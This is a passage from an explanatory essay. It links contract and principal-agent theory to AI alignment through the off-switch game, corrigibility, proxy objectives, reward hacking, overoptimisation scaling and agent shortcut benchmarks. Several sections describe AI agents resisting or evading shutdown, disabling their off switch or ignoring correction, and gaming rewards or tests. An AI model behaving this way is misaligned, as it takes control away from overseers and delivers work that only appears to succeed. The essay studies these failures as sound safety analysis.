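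Comparing the two groups' output shows which results become more likely when people work harder. Given an assumption about how much workers value extra money, the firm can then calculate how strongly any contract rewards a little more effort. Call this the contract's incentive, I. The test also shows how much average output a rose when the incentive rose from I_A to I_B. On certain assumptions about the cost of effort and the distribution of output, a third contract C will produce

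a_C = a_A · (I_C / I_A)^ε, where ε = ln(a_B / a_A) / ln(I_B / I_A).

The exponent ε measures how responsive the workers are. The firm never has to find out their cost of effort. The website owner was ruined because she got that cost wrong by one per cent.

Georgiadis and Powell tried the method on DellaVigna and Pope's data. The calculation is easy to follow for piece rates if we treat the participants as indifferent to risk, because I is then the piece rate. Raising the piece rate from 1 cent to 10 cents per thousand points increased the average score from 1,883 to 2,029, so ε is about 0.032. The table shows predictions for the other groups based on these two.

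| Pay per 1,000 points | Actual average score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1,883 | used in the test |
| 10 cents | 2,029 | used in the test |
| 40 cents | 2,132 | 2,122 |
| 1 dollar | 2,175 | 2,186 |
| Nothing | 1,521 | 0 |

Both predictions for higher piece rates are off by only about half a per cent. Georgiadis and Powell, who allow for some dislike of risk, got an average error of 0.66 per cent when predicting scores under one piece rate from scores under two others. They also predicted scores under a different kind of contract, a lump sum for reaching 2,000 points, with an average error of 2.7 per cent.

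The model is clearly wrong in the last row. It predicts that participants would do nothing without a reward for extra points, but the real ones did 70 per cent as much as those on the highest piece rate. Georgiadis and Powell leave this group out of their predictions. When they need to account for it, they add a constant to the incentive to represent boredom, pride or the fun of chasing a high score. They estimate this constant from the data and don't try to explain it.

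The model's predictions were less reliable in tests that compared a piece rate with a lump sum, and the worst was off by nearly 11 per cent. The model assumes that people choose their effort once, at the start. In the experiment, participants could watch their score as they worked, and many stopped shortly after passing 2,000, much like a salesperson who has met a quota.

Georgiadis and Powell also used each test to design an improved contract. On average, these contracts captured about 68 per cent of the extra profit available from the best possible contract, and about 75 per cent in a second experiment with data entry. These percentages are less certain than the predictions of scores, because they also had to estimate the best possible profit from a fitted model. Even so, a principal who knew neither the cost of effort nor the odds of each result got most of the benefit that the textbook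 model predicts for one who knows both.

The method still assumes a single number describes effort, and workers who can trade quantity against quality would require more test contracts. It also assumes the workforce stays the same. A test on Safelite's existing fitters would have measured the 22 per cent gain from effort but missed the equally large gain from a change in who worked there. A ten-minute task also can't show whether people would come to resent a contract after a year.

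The best-supported prediction is that people do more of what earns them more, at least when the work is easy to measure and they are doing it largely for money. Theorems about optimal contracts also depend on the size of this response. In Shearer's experiment, it differed almost fourfold between plots of land planted by the same firm, so anyone applying such a theorem to real workers has to measure the response among those workers, doing that job.

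## The theorem that an uncertain AI will let itself be switched off

Tree planters and glass fitters have their own interests, which a contract has to allow for. AI researchers have studied an agent with no such interests. It wants exactly what its principal wants but isn't sure what that is, so the principal, rather than the agent, has the hidden information.

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, proves that an AI can lose this reason if it is unsure what the human wants. The paper compares the human to a company and the AI to an employee, except that the two start with no conflict of interest. Problems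 arise only because nobody can specify in advance what the AI should do in every situation.

Their game is a simple case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework they had published a year earlier. Researchers now often call such games assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) defines them as games in which a human and a robot take turns acting and receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, their actions and a goal θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities by watching her. A solution is the pair of strategies that earns the highest expected reward.

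### The off-switch game

The AI moves first. It can act immediately, which is worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off. The human knows U, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring to her yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The AI's incentive to defer is the difference between the average of that and the better of its other two options:

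Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The theorem is that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. The proof is that max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least as high as the value of acting and the value of switching off. Deferring beats acting by the average loss the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain she allows.

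The human's decision has to depend on U. If lightning switched the AI off half the time, waiting would be worth half of E[U], so the AI would do better to act when E[U] is positive and switch itself off when it is negative.

The theorem has several other premises:

- The AI's payoff is the human's utility, and the AI recognises that the action might harm her.
- The human knows what the action is worth to her and always answers accordingly.
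- Her answer reaches the AI without error, and asking for it costs nothing.
- The AI maximises expected utility.
- There is only one round, and the AI can learn about her preferences only from her decision.

### Booking a hotel

Russell's example in *Human Compatible* (2019) is an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60 per cent of the time, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

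In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) also considers a range from −10 to 90. Rob is now 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, as the theorem requires, but gains only 0.5 by asking.

Now suppose that Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability e. Rob then books if Alice says yes and Rob hears her correctly, or if she says no and Rob mishears. Asking is worth

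0.9(1 − e) × 45 − 0.1e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e,

which falls below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Beyond that point, Rob does better to book without asking. The same calculation for Russell's original range gives a far more tolerant Rob.

| Possible value of the hotel | Booking at once | Asking | Error rate above which booking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26e | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41e | 1.2% |

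Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend this comparison to any belief and any pattern of human error. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the action is good or bad for the human, let g and l be its average gain and loss in those cases, and let r⁺ and r⁻ be the probabilities that she then decides correctly. Deferring beats acting if

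p⁻ · r⁻ · l > p⁺ · (1 − r⁺) · g.

The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she blocks by mistake. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool fails this test. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler has little idea, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

The formula also explains why the 1.2 per cent threshold is less alarming than it looks. The threshold applies when a mistake is as likely if Alice would love the hotel as if she hardly cares. Suppose instead that Rob hears perfectly, but Alice tosses a coin whenever the hotel is worth between −2 and 2 to her. She then decides wrongly 2 per cent of the time, yet asking is still worth 40.48, because she makes mistakes only when the choice hardly matters to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed errors of roughly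 this kind, which become rarer as the stakes rise, but mishearing and lying needn't follow that pattern.

### Neth's objections

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as analogous to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent has to choose an action f and can first learn, at no cost, which of several events E has happened. Good proved that

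Σ p(E) · max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where EU is expected utility and each maximum is taken over the available actions. The action that looks best now will still be available later, so the agent can always ignore what it learns and expect to do no worse.

Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility, and Neth doubts that every AI will do so. Some theories of rational choice, including one by the philosopher Lara Buchak, let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such an agent sometimes turns down free information because one of those bad outcomes is being misled by the evidence. Agents that won't assign exact probabilities can also avoid information. Developers might build AI systems like this on purpose, since many people are cautious in the same way and may want their assistants to be.

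The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth points out that correct updating is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. A sensible AI would also allow for faults in its own machinery. However small it thinks the chance of a faulty update is, it should refuse free information in some situations.

These two objections are weak in the original game. Whatever the hotel is worth, asking leaves Alice at least as well off as booking or doing nothing, so even a risk-averse Rob has no reason to avoid asking. If her answer takes effect automatically, Rob also doesn't need to update its beliefs. The objections apply when her answer might be misleading, or when Rob decides for itself what to do with it.

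Neth's strongest objection is that the AI may not have reliable access to the human's preferences. Some errors come from faults that engineers can repair, such as a noisy microphone, but people also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. An AI that ruled out such lies would understand people badly, and few developers would want to use it for important work.

With an error rate of 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7 to Rob, compared with 40 for booking at once. Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if it could then decide for itself. When Rob hears a no, there is about a 16 per cent chance that she wants the hotel. Her gain in that case would be large enough to make booking worth 2.8 on average, so Rob books whatever she says. Good's theorem still holds, because listening leaves Rob no worse off. But the theorem assumes that an agent can choose freely after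 learning something, and an AI that defers gives up that choice.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably wrong, if Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the point of the off-switch game was to make an AI safe without anyone having to specify human preferences correctly. If answers can mislead, the AI's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. A single failure could also be irreversible. In one of Russell's examples, an AI considers a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people won't mind, it may go ahead without asking.

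### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption but still assumes that the human is perfectly rational and that both sides want the same thing.

In one example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

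| Human's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The pair's average payoff is then 1. But when the code is legacy code, she refuses on the computer where it works and agrees on the one where it fails. The AI therefore does better to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which is the most the pair can get.

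If the AI could tell her which kind of code it had written, it would always ask, and they would earn 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Unlike the 2017 theorem, this result doesn't require the human to know everything about the situation.

The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a little communication can make the AI defer less. The table below adapts the paper's example to three kinds of code and four kinds of computer, with all twelve combinations equally likely.

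| Human's computer | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the AI can't say which code it has, it should always ask. The human then agrees only on computer 4, and the payoffs add up to 60, compared with 59 if the AI ran Z without asking.

If the AI can attach one of two labels to its request, its best plan is to label X and Y differently and run Z without asking, for a total of 79. If it always asked, it would have to use the same label for Z as for X or Y, and the total would be at most 78. With three labels it can identify every kind of code, so it goes back to always asking and the total rises to 83.

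(These payoffs are two-thirds of the published ones for the case where all three kinds of code are equally likely, apart from the 3, which would have been 2. With the published figures, an AI with two labels does equally well by always asking, so the example needs a slight change to prove the point.)

In this example, the AI with two labels still asks two-thirds of the time. Garber and colleagues can make the AI ask as rarely as they like by making Z more common and Z's payoffs smaller. They also show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less.

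An AI that skips the question in these games is doing what is best for the human, as measured by the model's payoffs. Garber and colleagues argue that those payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, in which case an AI that avoids being switched off in order to maximise them could do harm. They say they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### When the AI has the wrong objective

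Garber's AI has the right payoffs. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in them. An incorrigible AI is one that resists correction or shutdown.

Carey's AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows which value θ has, while the AI thinks the two equally likely. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong and the AI works with 2 + 52θ. This faulty AI is just as unsure about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

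In 5 per cent of cases, θ has the harmful value and the faulty AI loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45 to the average, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result. A shutdown instruction that the AI is free to ignore doesn't help. If programmers make the AI obey such instructions automatically, the human can recommend the safe action every time and shut the AI down if it does anything else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But this fails if the faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the button works.

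The theorem gives an AI a reason to defer only if it thinks the action might be harmful, but the faulty AI's uncertainty doesn't include that possibility. Carey argues that a shutdown button is a last resort for when something else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on every other part of the system being right. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it.

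Even an AI that starts out suitably uncertain may see a better option than deferring, according to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. It could learn as much as possible about people's preferences by watching them and then act on its own. The off-switch game excludes this option because the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the AI had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide.

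Adam Gleave, commenting on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, which he wrote with Rachel Freedman, thinks this may be acceptable if the AI has learned the preferences perfectly. But if its model of people is wrong, it could become convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream and dismiss their plea for chocolate as a bias against admitting it.

### Where an incentive to defer remains

Gleave also says that, as far as he knows, the inventors of the framework never believed it solved the problem Carey raised. Their theorem can still be useful, even if it is not a guarantee, as a counterexample to the argument that any capable AI with a goal must resist being switched off. It also shows that the difference comes from the AI treating the human's decision as evidence about its own goal.

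Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if the human makes mistakes, an AI will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences. A system that keeps only a single best guess lacks this reason to defer. The way developers collect data can also make people look less rational than they are. Developers often ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two, and someone forced to choose may answer differently the next day.

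Developers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty gives the AI a stronger incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax three of the theorem's assumptions and find that some of the resulting failures are mild or easy to repair. For example, suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions, worth −1 and 1. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to shut down. The AI does better if it stays on, does nothing for now and proposes the other action next. It disobeys the order, but it doesn't carry out the action she rejected. If the human can also answer "wait", she can reject a proposal without ending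 the game. The AI can then infer from an order to shut down that nothing else is worth trying either, so it has no reason to disobey.

Human error is a bigger problem over many rounds, because long plans are hard to judge. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking about small steps instead, but then the burden of asking adds up. In the hotel example, Rob should stop asking if the burden of a question exceeds 8 with Russell's range, or 0.5 with the range from −10 to 90. An assistant that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. Gleave would prefer one that asks only when it is really unsure, provided it is unsure at the right times.

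How the AI interprets people's actions also matters. In an example from Lazarski and Fisac, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. The human wants a shape that needs the next block at the side. The robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants an L, for which the next block could go at the side or on top. She puts it at the side. If the robot assumes that she is building as though she were alone, it treats this move as only twice as likely under her real goal as under the L. The probability it gives her real goal then rises from 30 to 46 per cent, so it completes the L, and she could not have prevented this with any move.

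A robot that expects the human to choose informative moves will infer that she doesn't want an L, because she would have put the block on top if she did. It will then build the right shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works in a single step for a certain class of tasks. Other researchers worry that such a robot could go wrong if the human isn't trying to inform it.

Solving larger assistance games used to be impractical. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero is the first scalable method for solving them, and it has given effective help in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is evidence that an AI can help people while unsure of their aims, but not that the AI would let them switch it off.

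Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty alone. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking a shutdown instruction above every other goal, so that no success at a task could justify ignoring it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separate utility functions to guarantee that an AI accepts correction in an adapted version of Garber's game. A careless programmer like the one Carey describes could make these designs fail too, by getting the ranking wrong or by building an AI that doesn't recognise the instruction. But a ranking is much easier to check than a complete account of what a person wants.

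## Theorems about goals that are only partly measured

Employers rarely have a complete account of what they want. They measure and pay for only part of it. Decades ago, economists worked out how this affects an agent's effort, and several theorems about AI build on their result.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Both could be right, because time spent on test practice can't be spent on anything else.

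Suppose that the agent puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. If the contract gets him to do some of each, the best payment per unit of measured output is

(B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which one task gets harder as he does more of the other. As before, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure.

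If the measure is perfect, the denominator is 1. If both tasks are also worth 1 per unit of effort, the best payment is 1 when the tasks don't interfere with each other and 0.5 when C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The best payment rises above 1 when work on one task makes the other easier, so that C₁₂ is negative. The payment can also be negative, which means the principal penalises something she values to protect something she values more.

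Sometimes the best contract pays nothing at all for the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom prove this for a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he takes care. Flat pay is the best linear contract, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, if

- his cost depends only on his total effort, not on how he divides it;
- he is willing to do some work without a bonus;
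- the job is worthless without any of the unmeasured work.

To illustrate the proof, suppose the web designer is content to spend 40 hours on the site, divided between features, which the owner can count, and security, which she can't. The site's value is the hours spent on features times the hours spent on security, divided by 4. Under flat pay he doesn't mind how he spends the 40 hours, so he divides them equally when she asks him to, and the site is worth 100. If she pays any bonus for features, however small, he spends all 40 hours on features and the site is worth nothing.

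The result depends on the last two conditions. If a site without security were still worth something, a bonus that drew enough extra hours of feature work could beat flat pay. If the designer did nothing without a bonus, flat pay would get the owner nothing. Models with a single task usually assume that agents do no work without a bonus, which is harmless there but can reverse the answer with two tasks.

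The theory fits the FBI offices that wrote more pages once the bureau started counting them, as well as a study of electronics firms that Holmström and Milgrom cite. In that study, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents on commission was how hard the firm found measuring each person's sales. The theory also suggests giving the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, on flat pay.

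### A reward function as an incomplete contract

A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one for a job of any complexity, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Economists call contracts with such gaps incomplete. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because it leaves open what happens if the peas are rotten.

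*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour in training, is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

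The comparison suggests that if developers can't reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperating with other drivers, they may have to weaken its reward for speed, as a school might stop paying for test scores. Selling the project to the agent would mean giving the AI the person's true utility function, which nobody can write down. Developers might get closer by rewarding the AI for wider results. For example, a system that labels photographs could lose reward when its labels bring the company bad publicity.

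Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also identify a difference between human workers and robots. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box he carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase in his path. He walks around the vase because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and because he would feel guilty about breaking the vase. A robot with the same incentives and no knowledge of those terms knocks it over. An AI that has learned what people object to may supply some of the missing terms, but the next theorem is about an agent that supplies none.

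### What a proxy leaves out

A proxy is a measurable objective used in place of what the principal wants. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the world as a list of features that are all good for a person. Resources are limited, improving any feature uses some of them, and each feature has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

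The proof is by contradiction. If some unmentioned feature were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the robot could not already have maximised it. In one of the paper's examples, a website recommends content to maximise advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but sacrifices variety and the community's well-being.

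The theorem requires each feature to compete with the others for resources. If a secure website attracted more visitors by earning their trust, a robot that maximised visits would have a reason to keep it secure. As with the teachers, much depends on whether work on the unmeasured goal hinders or helps the measured one.

Driving a feature to its minimum may still be worthwhile overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also claim that true utility eventually falls. They assume that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. They prove that the robot then lowers true utility by any amount you choose, provided that some unmentioned feature can fall low enough.

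Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), tests this claim with a simple example. Let x be happiness and y be beauty. True utility is x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best achievable state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. The table shows what happens as the optimiser reduces beauty to increase happiness.

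| Beauty | Most happiness affordable | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Reducing beauty from 3 units to 2 raises happiness by 0.42, while removing the last unit raises it by only 0.08. The optimiser still removes the last unit, so it ends with no beauty and a true utility of about 4.25.

Whether this is a loss depends on where the world started. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each feature, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference, and Neth concludes that it is too weak. The second world avoids a loss because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −2, true utility would end at about 2.3, worse than either starting point. The theorem doesn't specify how low real features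 can go.

Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible value. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better than which. The optimiser does exactly the same damage as before, yet compactness fails. Every state is now better than 0, including affordable ones in which beauty has fallen without limit. (The definition ignores the minimum values.)

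Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in any state that is truly best, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. If this holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

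Actual Balance gives the right answer in both cases. The condition holds from 3 units of each, because no feasible state without beauty is as good as the present, but fails from 2 units of each, because one such state is better. However, the condition is close to the conclusion it supports. Anyone who uses it has to judge how today's world compares with every feasible world in which the feature is at its minimum. This is easy for a feature like breathable air and much harder for the variety of articles on a website.

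### Stopping early and changing the proxy

These results don't show how soon the harm arrives. If happiness and beauty both start at 2 units, an optimiser could first raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which takes true utility from 4 to 6. After that, it has to give up beauty to gain more happiness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can't overoptimise if it keeps every feature the proxy omits unchanged and the proxy values the remaining features correctly. They also prove that the person can reach the best state by repeatedly changing the proxy to cover whichever features matter most and least at the time, while the robot holds the others fixed.

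Neth objects that both methods require people to measure or control the features that were too hard to measure in the first place. Stopping the AI when things seem to be getting worse is less demanding, but it works only if people notice in time and the AI lets them switch it off. In the example, being able to measure beauty would be worth about 2.4, the gain from maximising true utility instead of the proxy.

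A proxy can also go wrong by treating a means as an end, even if it leaves nothing out. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, presents a theorem by Marklund and colleagues about such proxies. Suppose an agent can win a prize worth 20 points but must first pass through a stage that loses it 1 point, and a new chance comes only about once in 100 steps. Going for the prize each time earns about 0.19 points per step. If the proxy awards 1 point for each step spent at that stage, an agent that stays there forever scores 1 point per step on the proxy but actually loses 1 point per step. Something similar happened when researchers trained a system on people's judgements of short clips from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the system stopped at the top of the ladder.

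### Wang and Huang's axioms

Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to this problem in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They derive reward hacking from five axioms and conclude that it is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", whatever alignment method developers use.

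In their model, an AI divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and tone. Let w be what a quality is worth to the principal and r the reward for it. The AI acts as if the quality were worth

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the AI's behaviour. The qualities that the evaluation omits get the lowest weight relative to their true worth, so the AI puts too little effort into them.

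The proof does not show how large the loss is. Suppose there are two qualities, each worth 1, and each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation rewards only the first, with r = 1. The ideal is to divide effort equally between the two.

| λ | Effort on the omitted quality | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

Distortion is inevitable in all three rows, but in the first it hardly matters.

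The first axiom, that good work has more than one quality, is true of nearly everything people ask of language models.

The second is that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work. Trained models usually meet this condition too, because a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, typically gives a single number. That number can depend on every quality at once, so Wang and Huang's inference that it covers only one dimension does not follow. The designer who bought the website project chose the best action because he cared about one number, his profit. In Wang and Huang's formula, if the score rewarded every quality at its true worth, r would equal w throughout and the distortion would disappear. The proof therefore also assumes that the score gives no weight to some qualities.

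Real reward models do get the weights wrong. If the people who rate answers can't tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward model will score flattery too highly. Developers can reduce this error in the weights, and it doesn't follow from the score being a single number.

Under the third axiom, the AI's behaviour responds to evaluation. Trained models clearly satisfy this, or training would be useless. But the proof also assumes that the AI exactly maximises a weighted sum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains why trained models don't exactly maximise anything they were trained on. They are limited in size and learn from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution. A vision model may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves around them, then fail when the background changes. A language model might likewise neglect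 a quality that training rewarded, or keep one that training ignored. Maier and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because it is another way for behaviour to depart from what developers intended. It also means the theorem can't guarantee the direction of the error in a particular model.

Resources are finite, as the fourth axiom requires, but this causes distortion only where qualities compete for them. In the model, more effort always improves every quality, so effort is always scarce. An AI answering a simple question, however, may get both the facts and the tone right with computing power to spare. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when the same effort improves several qualities.

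The fifth axiom concerns AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of interacting tools. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A team that could evaluate five qualities per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools but only 10 per cent with 100. The count is plausible, though many of the interactions may be unimportant.

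Wang and Huang's first theorem shows only that there is some loss, which doesn't support their inference that hacking becomes more severe without limit as coverage falls. With many equally valuable qualities, λ = 0.5 and everything else as in the table, the loss is 5 per cent if the evaluation covers half of the qualities. It is only 0.5 per cent if the evaluation covers one in a hundred, because so few measured qualities draw little effort away from the rest. The loss becomes large again if the evaluation rewards those few qualities very heavily, so coverage alone doesn't determine the size of the loss.

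The claim about "any alignment method" is also narrower than it sounds, because it applies only to methods that leave λ above zero and some qualities without reward. Whether a given method does so has to be checked separately. The theory is still useful for deciding which qualities to examine. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) has a tool based on it that lists the qualities a set of tests neglects. If no test concerns honesty, the tool gives honesty the highest possible risk score. The score measures test coverage, so someone still has to find out whether the model is dishonest.

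### Overoptimisation in experiments

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of training a language model increasingly hard against an imperfect reward model. They used a fixed model's scores in place of human judgement. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, its score from this fixed model first rose and then fell, much as in the example of happiness and beauty.

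Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to this picture. Let M be the number of comparisons between answers used to train the reward model, and let K measure how far training may move the language model from its starting point. They prove that, in a simplified model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

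Once the amount of optimisation, K, exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Feedback also has sharply diminishing returns, because doubling the improvement requires quadrupling log M. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

In the experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. Real people may be less consistent than that model, but the results support the advice to stop early and indicate how a developer might choose when to stop.

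The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation under several approaches, including training on human feedback, with and without a separate reward model, and choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. These findings are evidence that the problem is widespread, but they do not prove that it affects every method.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that reward hacking doesn't always appear. It simulates training with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers and sometimes accepts bad ones. At the start, the verifier accepts two-thirds of the answers, and half of those are hacks, so a third of all answers are correct. If acceptance then rises to 90 per cent and 60 per cent of accepted answers are hacks, 36 per cent of all answers are correct, up from a third. If 70 per cent are hacks, only 27 per cent are correct. Correctness soon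 fell in one simulated setting and rose throughout in another, although both started from the same figures. The results differed because of the answers that the verifier rejected, which affect what the system learns.

### How often AI agents take a shortcut

Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave her pupils answers to a state test to improve her own rating. This made the test worthless even as a measure of what it covered, whereas the theorems above are mainly about neglect of what a test doesn't cover. Wang and Huang offer only conjectures about AI systems that undermine their own evaluation. Recent experiments with AI agents are often closer to the teacher's case.

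In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to build models that predict values in a table of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on data the agent never saw. In one task, the same sources of data, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of learning a rule that would work for new sources.

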